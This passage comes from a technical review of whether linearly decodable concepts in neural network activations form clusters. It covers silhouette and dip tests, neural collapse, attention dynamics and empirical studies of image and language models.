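The opposite error occurs when the evenly filled twelve-unit line is cut in half. The average silhouette is 2 − (5/4) ln 3, or about 0.63, even though there is no gap between the halves. For a point *x* units from the outer end of its half, the mean distance to its own half is *a* = (*x*² + (6 − *x*)²)/12, and the mean distance to the other half is *b* = 9 − *x*. At the outer end, *a* is 3 and *b* is 9, so the silhouette is 0.67. It rises to 0.76 a little over two units in, then falls to 0 at the cut, where both distances are 3.

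By the usual rule of thumb, that is reasonable clustering, even though the line has no gap or dip in density. The Davies-Bouldin index is also good, at (1.5 + 1.5)/6 = 0.5.

We can then obscure the line by giving every point 4,095 more coordinates, each drawn independently from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The means of the line's two halves are 6 units apart, like those of the two bell-shaped classes.

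| Data | Best linear accuracy | Silhouette | Davies-Bouldin | Density along the concept's axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two bell-shaped classes, 4,096 dimensions | 99.87% | 0.002 | 21.3 | Two humps |
| Even line, one dimension | 100% | 0.63 | 0.5 | Flat |
| Even line plus 4,095 noise coordinates | 100% | 0.002 | 21.3 | Flat |

The first and third data sets have practically identical scores, so no cutoff on either measure could distinguish them, although one consists of two clusters and the other varies continuously. Neither a low score nor a high score therefore shows whether a concept is graded or forms clusters. For example, a silhouette near zero reported for a language model could come from either kind of concept.

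### Groups found by an algorithm

Another approach is to divide the activations with an algorithm and check whether the groups are sensible. K-means is a popular choice, but it always returns as many groups as the researcher requests. Pinto, Marques and Lopez (2026) tested it on continuous data in *Drawing Lines in Psychological Space*. They simulated several data sets, each with 2,000 observations of six variables, and chose the number of groups that gave the highest silhouette. They also ran the algorithm repeatedly from different random starting points and used the ARI to compare the results with one another rather than with true labels.

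When the variables were uncorrelated and followed a single bell curve, the best solution had seven groups and a silhouette of about 0.115, and the runs often produced different groupings (average ARI 0.34). When the variables were correlated, so that the cloud was elongated, K-means cut it into two halves. The silhouette was still modest, at about 0.26, but every run produced the same division (ARI 1.00). For comparison, data simulated with five real groups had a silhouette of about 0.82.

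Pinto and colleagues found much the same pattern in a survey of 8,360 university students who completed six questionnaires, most of them about anxiety. K-means divided the students almost equally into a group with generally low scores and a group with generally high scores. The silhouette was about 0.31 and the ARI between runs was 0.999. They interpret the split as a line drawn through a continuum of severity, but its similarity to their result from the elongated cloud can't rule out real groups among the students.

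This matters for probes because a concept may vary along the longest axis of the activations, and k-means would then tend to cut across that axis. On the evenly filled line, it places its boundary at the midpoint, so its groups match the labels with an ARI of 1 even though there are no clusters. Density-peak clustering is a better test here because, with enough points, it finds no drop in density along the line where it could place a boundary.

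The algorithm has trouble with the two bell-shaped classes, however. They have two density modes, but the algorithm has to estimate density from each point's neighbours. With 1,000 points per class in 4,096 dimensions, roughly a third of the points would have a nearest neighbour from the other class. The algorithm could therefore fail to find separate peaks because there are too few points for the number of dimensions. The problem is less severe if the activations lie close to a surface of much lower dimension.

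In *An Empirical Study into Clustering of Unseen Datasets with Self-Supervised Encoders*, Lowe, Haurum and colleagues (2024) found evidence of such surfaces in image networks. They passed 26 image data sets through networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and grouped the activations with several clustering algorithms. They then measured how well the groups matched human labels using adjusted mutual information, which, like the ARI, corrects for chance agreement.

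They also computed the silhouette of the groups the algorithms found. Across networks and data sets, groupings with higher silhouettes tended to match the labels better, even in the original space of 768 or 2,048 dimensions. The relationship became stronger after they reduced the activations to 50 dimensions with UMAP, a method that links each point to its nearest neighbours and arranges the points in a smaller space so that linked points stay close together.

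This finding supports using the silhouette as a rough guide to which network will group unlabelled images usefully, but not as a test of whether a particular concept forms clusters. On photographs of house numbers, the silhouettes were comparable to those for other data sets, but the groups barely matched the digit labels, with average agreement of at most 12 per cent for any network. Lowe and colleagues inspected the groups and found that they corresponded more to the colour and font of the digits. For untrained networks, the silhouette was not a good guide to label agreement.

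Lowe and colleagues note that UMAP does not preserve distances, and the silhouette score is based entirely on distances. UMAP can compress dense regions of a continuous cloud into tight groups and leave gaps where the cloud is only sparse. The settings Lowe and colleagues used also allowed neighbouring points to overlap completely, which favours tight groups. A high silhouette score after UMAP may therefore be partly a product of the reduction. One way to check is to run the same procedure on simulated continuous data with the same number of points and a similar overall spread, and see whether the score is just as high.

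### Testing for separate peaks

A more direct test uses only the direction along which the concept varies, so that variation in other directions doesn't obscure the difference between the classes. We fit a probe to one set of inputs, project a second set onto the probe's direction and examine how the resulting scores are distributed.

The second set must be new, because a direction fitted to noise can produce convincing clusters in its own training data. Suppose 200 points come from a single bell-shaped cloud in 4,096 dimensions and we randomly label half of them positive. The averages of the two halves will differ by about 9 standard deviations through chance alone. Projected onto the line between those averages, the 200 points form two humps that are farther apart than the two real classes above. New points from the same cloud form only one hump when projected onto the same line.

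With the real classes, a direction fitted to only 20 examples of each leaves the humps 1.7 standard deviations apart on new data, and they merge into one. The separation grows to about 3.3 standard deviations with 100 examples of each class and 5.4 with 1,000. A single hump may therefore mean that the probe's direction is poor, and checking whether the shape changes as the training set grows can help test this.

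Hartigan's dip test, published by J. A. Hartigan and P. M. Hartigan in 1985, replaces judgement by eye with a number. It uses the cumulative distribution, a curve that gives the share of points at or below each value. As *Selective Clustering Annotated using Modes of Projections* (2018) explains, this curve has a single s-shape when the data have one peak and a double s-shape when they have two. The dip measures how far the observed curve is from the nearest curve with only one peak. *Z-Dip* (2025) gives the formula

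Dip(*F*_N) = inf_{*G* ∈ 𝒰} sup_x |*F*_N(*x*) − *G*(*x*)|

where *F*_N is the cumulative distribution of the *N* observed points and 𝒰 is the set of all single-peaked distributions. For each candidate *G*, we find the largest vertical distance between the two curves. The dip is the smallest such distance that any candidate can achieve.

To decide whether a dip is too large to be due to chance, researchers compare it with the dips of random samples from a uniform distribution. *Post-clustering difference testing* (2022) describes the uniform as intuitively the hardest single-peaked distribution to distinguish from one with several peaks. The p-value is the probability that a uniform sample of the same size has a larger dip than the one observed.

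The dip test classifies both examples correctly. The two bell-shaped classes have a dip of about 0.09 along the line through their means, while the dip of 1,000 uniform points rarely exceeds 0.02. The evenly filled line is uniform, so its dip shrinks towards zero as the sample grows.

Two bell curves three standard deviations apart have separate peaks, but their dip statistic is only about 0.017. A uniform sample of 100 points typically has a dip of about 0.03, so a study of that size would often miss the two peaks. At two standard deviations apart, the curves combine into a single peak.

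Rare concepts are also hard to detect with the dip test. If one input in a hundred has the property, the dip cannot exceed 0.005 in the full distribution, however far those inputs lie from the rest. Researchers can avoid this by including similar numbers of positive and negative cases. In very large samples, even a trivial departure from a single peak can be statistically significant, so it helps to report the size of the dip as well as its p-value. *Z-Dip* proposes a standardised version of the test with one significance threshold for all sample sizes, and a correction for distortions in large samples.

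The dip test can also be run without a probe. *An Effective and Efficient Approach for Clusterability Evaluation* (2016) applies it to the distances between all pairs of points, on the idea that clustered data should have one peak for distances within clusters and another for distances between them. In simulations, the test correctly classified every data set with a single cluster, and it missed the clusters in only 3 of 1,000 two-dimensional data sets with three close clusters. However, the simulated clusters had at most ten dimensions. In the 4,096-dimensional example, distances average 90.5 within clusters and 90.7 between them, each with a standard deviation of about 1, so they form a single peak and the test would miss the clusters.

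### When the data leave out the middle

All of these methods can wrongly indicate separate clusters if the researcher collected only clear cases. Suppose a network represents sentiment along the evenly filled twelve-unit line, but the data set contains only strongly negative reviews, from the first four units, and strongly positive ones, from the last four. The activations then leave the middle four units empty. Their silhouette is 0.83, their Davies-Bouldin index is 0.25, and their dip is 0.125, which is larger than the dip of the two real clusters.

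Held-out data can't show whether the network or the dataset produces a gap between clusters, because they come from the same collection and also lack lukewarm reviews. Collecting more reviews of the same kind doesn't help either. The gap remains as the sample grows, so it looks real, even though the network would have placed lukewarm reviews there if the dataset had included them. The film reviews that Tigges and colleagues wrote from a template have this limitation as evidence about clusters, but they were designed to find a sentiment direction, and clear cases work well for that.

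Inputs of intermediate strength can help show whether a network represents sentiment by degree or in separate clusters. A researcher could ask people to rate adjectives ranging from "dreadful" through "passable" to "superb", put each one into the same template, and project the resulting activations onto a direction fitted to other sentences. If the middling adjectives fill the gap between the negative and positive groups in roughly the order of their ratings, the network represents sentiment by degree, at least for those sentences. If each one falls into either the negative or the positive group, with a sudden jump at some rating, that is good evidence of separate clusters. If they form a third group, that would suggest the network treats "neutral" as a distinct category.

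Individual inputs should be plotted, not just their average. If half of the middling reviews fall in the negative group and half in the positive group, their average lies in the empty band between the groups even though none of the reviews do. The type of intermediate input also matters, because a review that praises the acting and condemns the plot contains two strong sentiments, and its activation may differ from that of a review that calls the whole film passable.

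The number of intermediate inputs affects the density but not whether a gap exists. If people mostly post reviews of films they loved or hated, a representative sample will have few reviews in the middle, and even a network that represents sentiment smoothly will show two density modes. Adding enough lukewarm reviews would remove the valley without changing the network. A dip test on natural text therefore reflects both the network and the mix of inputs. To separate them, researchers can choose inputs spread evenly across the range of human ratings and check whether a valley remains.

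## Why training may pull classes into clusters

A linear probe can decode a concept that forms no clusters, but training could still produce clusters whenever it makes a concept decodable. Unlike fitting a probe, training a classifier moves the activations, and it keeps moving them after a boundary already separates the classes. Several theories predict that activations will gather into groups because of the training objective or the network's design. These theories are the best argument that decodability and clusters arise together.

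### Neural collapse

Most classifiers end in a linear step that works much like a probe. Each class *c* has its own weights *w*_c, and its score is *w*_c·*h*, where *h* is the last activation before this step. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and the cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability. With two classes, if the correct class's score is higher by *m*, the loss is log(1 + e^−*m*). This is 0.13 when *m* is 2 and 0.007 when *m* is 5, but it never reaches zero, so training can keep lowering the loss after the network classifies all its training data correctly.

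In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) called this stage the terminal phase and described a pattern in it that they named neural collapse. The last-layer activations of each class converge on their class mean until the variation within the class is negligible. The class means become equally distant from their overall average and from one another, forming the corners of a regular simplex, such as an equilateral triangle or a regular tetrahedron. Each class's classifier weights line up with its mean, measured from the overall average, and the classifier comes to choose the class whose mean is nearest to the activation.

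Theorists explain why the spread disappears using a simplified model in which training can set every activation freely. Training minimises the cross-entropy plus a small penalty on the squared lengths of the activations and weights. Suppose two examples with the same label have different activations. If we move both activations to their midpoint, the average cross-entropy of the two examples does not rise, because the loss is convex. The average squared length of the activations falls by a quarter of the squared distance between them. The move therefore always lowers the total, so at the optimum all examples with the same label share one activation.

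This argument depends on the penalty. Cross-entropy alone does not change when an activation moves at right angles to all the classifier's weights, so minimizing it does not require removing variation in those directions.

If collapse were complete, the trained labels would form clusters in every sense, with gaps, density modes and compact groups. A linear probe could decode each label and any grouping of labels, such as animals against vehicles, but nothing that varies within a label. If all photographs of dogs had the same activation, for instance, no probe could recover the size of the dog. A probe that does recover size is evidence that the collapse is incomplete.

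Collapse on training data also may not carry over to new inputs, which determine a probe's held-out accuracy. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that a ResNet18 image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 photographs did not show collapse on test images. In several other settings, more collapse on training data was associated with worse performance on test data or new tasks.

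### Concepts that were never labels

A network may also group examples by properties it was never trained to name. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, tested this with an artificial language in which each input had one of two colours and one of four shapes. The network had to predict one of eight labels, such as "red circle". The inputs used finer words, such as "dark red" and "small circle", along with an identifying number, so "red" was never a word or a label by itself. Nothing in the labels indicated that a red circle had more in common with a red square than with a blue star.

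The researchers trained small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, on 800 examples and compared the similarities between activations with two predictions. The first was that examples sharing more attributes would have more similar activations. The second was neural collapse, in which similarity depends only on the label. After about 30 epochs (passes through the data), the largest model's activations reflected shared colours and shapes. By epoch 10,000, this structure had weakened and the activations had moved towards the collapsed arrangement.

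Once collapse is complete, a concept can be linearly decodable without forming a single cluster. Suppose 100 examples sit at each of eight equally distant points, one for each combination of colour and shape. The red examples are spread over four clusters, but a linear probe can still tell red from blue without error, because a hyperplane can divide the corners of a simplex in any way. A red circle is no closer to a red square than to a blue star. The silhouette for colour is about 0.25, and all of it comes from pairs with the same class label, which sit at the same point. An arbitrary grouping, such as red circles, red squares, blue triangles and blue stars against the rest, would have the same silhouette and the same perfect accuracy.

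Zhao and colleagues also found that the label-driven arrangement was generally strongest near the output, while shared attributes could remain visible in earlier layers. Interpretability researchers often probe those earlier layers, where neural collapse is less useful as a guide.

### Collapse in language models

A language model is also a classifier, since it predicts the next token from a fixed vocabulary, but its training does not meet the conditions under which researchers expect neural collapse. *Linguistic Collapse* (Wu and Papyan, 2024) lists four: there are no more classes than dimensions plus one, each class has the same number of examples, similar inputs share a label, and training continues long after the error reaches zero. Language models have far more tokens than dimensions, some tokens are much more common than others, and the models usually see their training data only a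 few times.

Wu and Papyan trained 230 small language models on TinyStories, a collection of simple machine-written stories. The models had 64 to 1,024 dimensions and a vocabulary of 29,233 tokens. Over half the stories begin "Once upon a time", but only about three quarters of those continue with a comma, so the same context can have different labels.

Larger models and longer training brought the activations closer to their class means, relative to the distances between means. Stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, had the same effect, as the theory would suggest. The class means could not form a simplex, but they became more evenly spread over a sphere. The classifier's weights did not become better aligned with the class means as the models grew. The models, which had up to 205 million parameters, moved towards collapse but remained well short of it.

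The theory's prediction changes when several tokens could come next, because the target is then a set of probabilities instead of a single label. By the midpoint argument, contexts with identical probabilities should still share an activation, but contexts with slightly different probabilities should have slightly different activations. With the classifier's weights held fixed, the distance between the best activations for two contexts is at most proportional to the difference between their target probabilities. If the chance of "wonderful" instead of "awful" rises gradually from one review to the next, the same loss that collapses image classes favours activations that also shift gradually.

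Long contexts almost never repeat, so in practice each has only one next token in the training data. This is why Zhao and colleagues chose single labels for their artificial language. With enough capacity and time, a network could memorise each continuation and collapse. But a language model that sees most contexts once or a few times has to rely on what similar contexts share, which brings it closer to the case where each context has a probability distribution over next tokens.

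Measurements of larger models show little sign of collapse. In *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, Abrahao (2026) examined 14 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, with up to 6.9 billion parameters. He labelled each activation near the end of the network with the next token, and grouped the tokens into ten categories with K-means. He then divided the activations' total variance into three parts.

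| Source of variance | Share in 13 models | Share in GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|
| Different contexts for the same next token | 79–91% | 69% |
| Different tokens in the same category | 4–13% | 4% |
| Different categories | 4–12% | 28% |

The shares did not change consistently with model size, and Abrahao considers GPT-2 XL a degenerate case. In the Pythia models he followed through training, the share due to categories peaked at 15 to 21 per cent within the first thousand steps and fell to 5 to 7 per cent by mid-training. It then partly recovered in four of the six sizes, while the models' predictions kept improving.

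He argues that the remaining variance is stored information and proves part of this for a category with two tokens, *a* and *b*. The model chooses between them using a score *u*·*h*, where *u* is the difference between their weights. If every context in the category had the same activation, the model would give *a* the same probability every time. To use the context, it has to let the activations vary. Abrahao's lower bound on their variance *D* is

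*D* ≥ 16 *q*(1 − *q*) *I* / *R*²

where *q* is the average probability of *a*, *I* is the amount of information the context gives about the choice, and *R* is the largest allowed length of *u*.

The theorem is narrower than the paper's title. It shows that a whole category cannot collapse to one point when the choice within it depends on context, but two tight clusters, one for *a* and one for *b*, would satisfy the bound. The variance shares do not rule out gaps either. In the earlier example of two bell-shaped classes in 4,096 dimensions, 99.8 per cent of the variance lies within classes, yet the data form two clear humps along one direction.

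Abrahao's controls do more to weaken the case for clusters among token categories. Bell-shaped clouds of points with the same covariance as the tokens, but no linguistic content, came within a factor of 1.1 to 1.75 of the separation between his K-means groups. The structure had seemed very strong when he compared those groups with random regroupings of the same tokens. The bell-shaped baseline is strict, because the covariance itself reflects what the model has learned, but it leaves much less evidence of distinct groups.

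He also shows that an average cosine of −1/(*K* − 1) between class means, a popular sign of a simplex with *K* corners, does not establish that the means form one. Any *K* vectors of equal length that sum to zero have this average, however unevenly they are arranged, and subtracting the overall mean makes the class means sum to zero.

All of this work concerns next-token labels or categories built from them. Sentiment is not a token, but a language model can represent it because it helps predict many different words. Neural collapse therefore does not show whether favourable and unfavourable texts form two clusters.

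### Even spread in all directions

*Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers* (Mickus and Attieh, 2024) argues that isotropy, where activations vary equally in every direction, conflicts with both linear classification and high silhouette scores, which measure how compact and well separated clusters are. It infers from this that linear classifiers should produce clusters.

They express each goal in terms of squared distances between points. Isotropy, they argue, needs large distances between all pairs, but a high silhouette needs small ones between points that share a label. For the classifier, they use the identity

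*w*·*h* = ½(‖*h*‖² + ‖*w*‖² − ‖*h* − *w*‖²).

If an activation's length is fixed, its score for its own class rises as it moves closer to that class's weights, and its scores for other classes fall as it moves away from theirs. At the optimum this describes, all points with the same label coincide, as in neural collapse.

To check this, Mickus and Attieh took existing embeddings of words and sentences and adjusted them directly to improve a linear classifier. One of their four tests used film reviews labelled positive or negative. Across 1,000 updates, silhouette scores rose and isotropy fell in all four tests, and the correlation between the two measures ranged from −0.81 to −0.98. They did not test held-out data, and they note that their argument does not yet cover deep networks with non-linear steps.

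The paper's theoretical claim is too strong, because isotropy does not depend on large distances. IsoScore, the measure the paper uses, compares the variances in different directions and ignores their overall size. Three tight clusters at the corners of an equilateral triangle have equal variance in every direction of the plane, so they are perfectly isotropic, yet their silhouette is close to 1. A line can also separate any one of them from the other two.

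An evenly filled square is also isotropic, and a straight line can divide it into two halves with no gap between them, as with the strip described earlier. Linear classification therefore requires neither clusters nor unequal variance. The conflict in the film review experiment arises because, when each of the two labels collapses to a point, the embeddings vary along only one line in their 384-dimensional space.

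The clusters in these experiments formed because training the classifier could move the points. Training a probe on a frozen network leaves the points where they are, so the probe's success is not evidence that they have moved closer together.

### Activation functions

Clusters might also come from the network's components, even without labels. After a linear step, a network usually applies a non-linear activation function to each neuron separately. The function's effect on a vector depends on the vector's direction relative to the neurons' axes. For example, tanh, which squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1, turns (2, 0) into (0.96, 0). It turns (1.41, 1.41), which has the same length as (2, 0), into (0.89, 0.89), which is about 30 per cent longer than (0.96, 0).

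*Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (Bird, 2025) compares ordinary tanh with a version that treats all directions alike, replacing a vector's length *r* with tanh(*r*) and keeping its direction. The two functions agree along the axes. Bird trained autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it, on the CIFAR photographs. He chose reconstruction because the labels in a classification task could themselves produce clusters. For the main comparison, he trained five networks with each function, keeping everything else identical, with 18 neurons in the layer he studied. The activation function came after that layer, so it could affect the layer's activations only through training.

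Bird plotted the activations that lay close to planes through pairs of axes. With ordinary tanh, these activations gathered during training into narrow beams along the axes or the diagonals, and the number of plotted points rose from about 2,000 to about 200,000 (one image can appear in several planes). With the direction-neutral version, the number stayed near 2,000 and the activations remained more smoothly spread. He found a similar contrast with Leaky ReLU, a function that, unlike tanh, does not level off for large inputs. Preliminary results also linked the beams to worse reconstruction.

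This is good evidence that a design choice can create groups that the task does not require. If so, clusters in a network's activations may reflect its components more than its concepts. But Bird relied on density plots and did not test statistically for separate groups. Deeper networks with the direction-neutral function also showed some clustering away from the axes, which he attributes to the task.

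A beam also differs from a compact cluster because its points share a direction but can lie at different distances from the origin. So even if the result extended to language models, a graded concept could vary continuously along a beam.

### Attention between tokens

In transformers, self-attention may draw activations together. At each layer, it updates a token's activation using a weighted average of information from other tokens, with more weight on closer matches. In a simplified model, activations are points on a sphere, and each moves towards the others with weights proportional to e^(β cos θ), where θ is the angle between two points and β controls how sharply attention focuses. At β = 10, a point with a cosine of 0.9 to the one being updated gets about 8,000 times the weight of a point at right angles to it. Similar tokens therefore attract each other strongly and become more similar.

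Rigollet (2025), in *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers*, shows that the tokens in this type of model eventually merge, but first spend long periods in several metastable (long-lived but temporary) clusters. *Clustered Attractor Manifolds and Dynamical Condensation in Self-Attention* (2026) gives a reason separate groups can last. If tokens are clearly more similar to their own group than to any other, attention between groups shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. *Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention* (2026) finds that rapidly changing attention can also trap tokens in intermediate positions.

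Most of this theory assumes fixed weights. *Training-Induced Escape from Token Clustering in a Mean-Field Formulation of Transformers* (Isobe, Inoue and Imaizumi, 2026) adds a trainable feedforward part, which processes each token separately. In this model, tokens cluster in the early layers and stay clustered through the middle ones, but training can separate them again near the output, where doing so lowers the loss. The attention weights stay fixed and are the same at every layer.

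A series of experiments published on the forum LessWrong, beginning with *Part 1: Do Metastable Token Clusters Exist in Trained Transformers?* (2026), tested the theory on GPT-2, BERT and ALBERT, three older families of language models. The prompts included an encyclopaedia article, computer code and a passage of French. Groups of tokens formed in every model, and many persisted over several layers. But the share of token pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.9 was 87 to 97 per cent in GPT-2 small on ordinary prompts and 1 to 16 per cent in the two largest GPT-2 models.

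Training seemed to reduce clustering. In an untrained GPT-2 large, about 75 per cent of pairs passed the same threshold, far more than in the trained version. In an untrained ALBERT, the tokens collapsed to nearly a single point by about the third layer. Under the theory, the interaction energy, a measure of the tokens' overall closeness, should also rise at every layer. But it fell at one or more layers in every trained model on every prompt, so something in those models pushes tokens apart.

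The measurements probably overstate how distinct the groups are. The clustering algorithm accepted groups as small as two tokens. Cosines can also be high without clusters if all activations share a large common component, and the experiments did not subtract the mean activation before computing them. Abrahao notes that a few extreme dimensions dominate GPT-2's final layer, which could raise the cosines in this way.

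The theory describes tokens within one text, but a probe for sentiment compares activations from many texts. Even well-separated token groups would therefore not show that a concept's classes form clusters. The tokens in each review could all gather at a single point, with that point shifting smoothly as reviews become more favourable.

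## Probes and cluster measures compared on the same networks

When researchers run probes and cluster measures on the same trained networks, probe accuracy and cluster scores often improve together, because both benefit when the class means move apart relative to the spread within each class. They can still diverge widely, especially when one class covers several groups or researchers look for density modes rather than compact groups.

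### Easy and hard sets of image classes

The closest agreement comes from Adaloglou, Senft and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Deep Clustering Methods Beyond ImageNet-1K*. They used iBOT, a vision transformer trained without labels on ImageNet-21K, which has about 11 million photographs in 10,450 classes. They compared the accuracy of a linear probe with the silhouette and Davies-Bouldin scores of the labelled classes and found an R² above 0.98 (their main text gives 0.97). R² is the share of the variation in one measure that a straight-line fit to the other explains.

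The data points in this comparison appear to be sets of image classes, all taken from one network. Adaloglou and colleagues built three easy sets, each containing the 1,000 classes that a different model recognised best. They compared these sets with their union, 1,000 random classes and ImageNet-1K, the standard collection of 1,000 classes.

| Set of classes | Linear probe accuracy | K-means accuracy |
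|---|---|---|
| Three easy sets | 95.7–96.0% | 54.2–55.4% |
| Union of the easy sets | 94.6% | 52.1% |
| ImageNet-1K | 81.5% | 41.9% |
| Random classes | 78.1% | 41.5% |

If these six sets are the data points, an R² of 0.98 is less impressive than it seems. Four of the probe accuracies are close to 95 per cent and two are close to 80, so a measure that gave one value to the four easier sets and another to the two harder ones would also have an R² of 0.98. The correlation shows that classes that are easier to decode are also more compact in this network, but not whether gaps or valleys separate any of them.

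K-means did much worse than the probe on the same activations. The researchers set it to find as many groups as there were classes, paired each group with one class and counted the images that fell in the right group. They suggest that well-separated classes may have irregular shapes, which K-means cannot capture. The algorithm's starting point may also explain part of the gap. If it places 1,000 centres on randomly chosen images, more than a third of the classes begin without a centre, and centres do not easily move between groups that are far apart.

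Adaloglou and colleagues replaced classes with more general ones, such as "chair" with "furniture", until only 3,987 labels remained. Probe accuracy rose from 46.7 to 51.6 per cent, while K-means accuracy fell from 23.4 to 19.4 per cent. A label like "furniture" can cover many groups of similar images. A probe classifies all of these images correctly if each scores higher for "furniture" than for any other label, but K-means accuracy counts only those in one cluster as correct.

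### Two kinds of false answer

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, studied hallucinations, which are fluent but false statements from language models. They used 12,293 prompts to ask LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. LLaMA answered 3,506 correctly.

They divided the false answers by how much the model had relied on the person's name. For each prompt, they blocked the flow of attention from the name and measured how far the model's next-token probabilities shifted. If the shift was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the false answer an associated hallucination, and otherwise an unassociated one. For example, a model may answer that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because it has learned a strong association between the two. If it gives a false birthplace for someone it has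 learned nothing about, the answer is unassociated.

The researchers then compared each type with the correct answers. They trained probes on 1,000 correct and 1,000 false answers, tested them on 200 of each, and averaged the results over five random splits.

| False answers | Model | Silhouette | Davies-Bouldin | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unassociated | LLaMA | 0.397 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Unassociated | Mistral | 0.327 | 1.13 | 0.92 |
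| Associated | LLaMA | 0.002 | 14.2 | 0.69 |
| Associated | Mistral | −0.001 | 25.3 | 0.63 |

The probes in the table used the last layer, while the silhouettes appear to come from layer 25 of 32, so the two do not describe exactly the same activations. The measures still agree well. Unassociated hallucinations are compact and easy to detect, while associated ones overlap with correct answers and are hard to detect.

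The silhouette alone could not have predicted the poor detection of associated hallucinations. The two bell-shaped classes in 4,096 dimensions, as many as LLaMA-3-8B's activations have, had the same silhouette even though a linear rule separated them almost perfectly. Cheang and colleagues had to train probes as well to show that associated hallucinations are hard to detect.

The high silhouettes for unassociated hallucinations do not establish two separate clouds either. If correct answers and unassociated hallucinations each formed a round cloud with equal spread in all 4,096 directions, a Davies-Bouldin index of 0.93 would put their means about 137 standard deviations apart, and even a crude probe would make no mistakes. The actual AUROC of 0.93 would result from two equal bell curves about 2.1 standard deviations apart, which is barely far enough for their combined distribution to have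 two peaks.

Unless the arrangement changes a lot between layer 25 and the last layer, the groups are therefore not two round clouds. They may be opposite ends of one long cloud, because the silhouette is high when most of the variation runs along the line between the class means. Or they may be distinct groups with some answers in the wrong one, such as lucky guesses among the correct answers. A histogram of new answers along the probe's direction would help distinguish these two possibilities.

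The way the researchers divided the hallucinations may also exaggerate the separation. They chose a threshold on a continuous quantity, the shift in probabilities. Comparing only unassociated hallucinations with correct answers leaves out the false answers that relied most on the person's name and so most resemble recall.

The groups may not reflect truth. Monthly visits to the person's Wikipedia page separate LLaMA's unassociated hallucinations from its correct answers with an AUROC of 0.87, without using any activations. For associated hallucinations, the AUROC is 0.48, about the same as guessing. Cheang and colleagues conclude that the activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something about the person, not whether the answer is true.

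### Layers and training objectives

Nguyen and Kornblith (2023), in *Probing clustering in neural network representations*, compared probes with clustering at each layer of an image classifier. They trained networks only on broad labels, such as "bird" and "furniture", each of which covered four finer classes. Their main data set had 13 broad labels and 52 finer classes.

At each layer, they trained a linear probe to predict the finer class. They also grouped the images under each broad label by agglomerative clustering, starting with every image in its own group and repeatedly merging the two groups whose merger added least to the spread within groups. They used adjusted mutual information and purity to measure how well the groups matched the finer classes. Purity is the accuracy obtained by assigning every image the most common class in its group.

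In a ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, probe accuracy rose at almost every layer. The match between groups and finer classes also tended to rise, but it fluctuated more, even between layers in the same block. The match was best at the end of the ResNet-50, but in VGG-16, an older classifier, it was best at the first of three fully connected layers near the output.

The two scores are not directly comparable. The probe apparently had to choose among all the finer classes, including easy distinctions such as a finch from a chair, while the clustering had to separate similar classes that shared one label. The clustering was also fairly weak. In the layer before VGG-16's output, purity was about 0.37 on three data sets, and any grouping of four equally common classes scores at least 0.25.

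The match improved substantially when Nguyen and Kornblith assigned the finer classes to broad labels at random, so that one label might cover a bird, a chair and two other unrelated things. They suggest that the network has to learn separate features for each finer class because classes that share a label have little in common. Whether a class forms a group in the activations therefore depends partly on which other classes share its training label, even when the photographs are the same.

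They also trained each network three times from different random starting points. The groups matched the finer classes about equally well in all three versions, but at most layers the algorithm grouped the images differently in each. We might expect this if the algorithm was dividing continuous variation, because small differences between networks could move the boundaries. In the last few layers of the networks trained on shuffled labels, however, the groups were much more consistent and matched the finer classes best.

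The choice of training objective also affected probes and clustering differently. Kornblith and colleagues trained networks on ImageNet with nine loss functions and regularisation methods, and found that softmax cross-entropy gave the best linear classifiers on new data sets. Nguyen and Kornblith later clustered the same networks' activations on photographs of flowers, pets and cars, and on aerial images of land use. Softmax cross-entropy often produced worse clusters than alternatives such as sigmoid cross-entropy or dropout, most clearly for the pets. However, the ranking of linear classifiers came from a broader set of tasks, so the choice of data may explain part of the difference.

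### When density peaks appear

*An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* applies density-peak clustering to ResNet152, a 152-layer image classifier, and to a vision transformer, both trained on ImageNet. Unlike K-means and agglomerative clustering, density-peak clustering can return a single group.

To make density estimation feasible, the method first estimates the activations' intrinsic dimension *d*, which is roughly the number of coordinates needed to describe the surface they lie on. The density around activation *i* is then

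ρᵢ = *k* / (*N* ω_d *r*ᵢ^*d*)

where *N* is the number of activations, *r*ᵢ is the distance to the *k*th nearest neighbour, and ω_d is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in *d* dimensions. The value of *d* matters a great deal. If the distance grows by 1 per cent, the volume of the ball grows by 22 per cent in 20 dimensions, but in 4,096 dimensions it grows by a factor of about 5 × 10¹⁷. The method keeps only the peaks that stand out clearly from random fluctuations in the estimate.

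At layer 34 of ResNet152, the distribution of activations has a single peak. By layer 97 it has two, one for animals and one for objects. Peaks for individual classes emerge only around layer 140. The accuracy of linear probes, by contrast, rises steadily through the network, as Alain and Bengio had found in other image classifiers. Linear probes can therefore partly decode the classes at layers where the classes don't have separate peaks.

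This is some of the most direct evidence from a trained network that linear decodability does not require density peaks. The method could have missed small peaks in the earlier layers, particularly if the intrinsic dimension is higher there, but it can detect peaks in this kind of data, since it found them for individual classes in later layers.

The peaks appear earlier in the vision transformer, where they develop more gradually and are already present in the middle of the network. The thesis also covers Image GPT, a model trained to generate images without labels. The model's density peaks do not correspond to ImageNet classes, but in its middle layers an activation's nearest neighbours tend to come from the same class, so classes can be locally well organised without forming peaks.

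In *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024) looked for density peaks in language models. They compared models given a few solved examples in the prompt (few-shot prompting) with models trained further on the task (fine-tuning), using the same questions for both.

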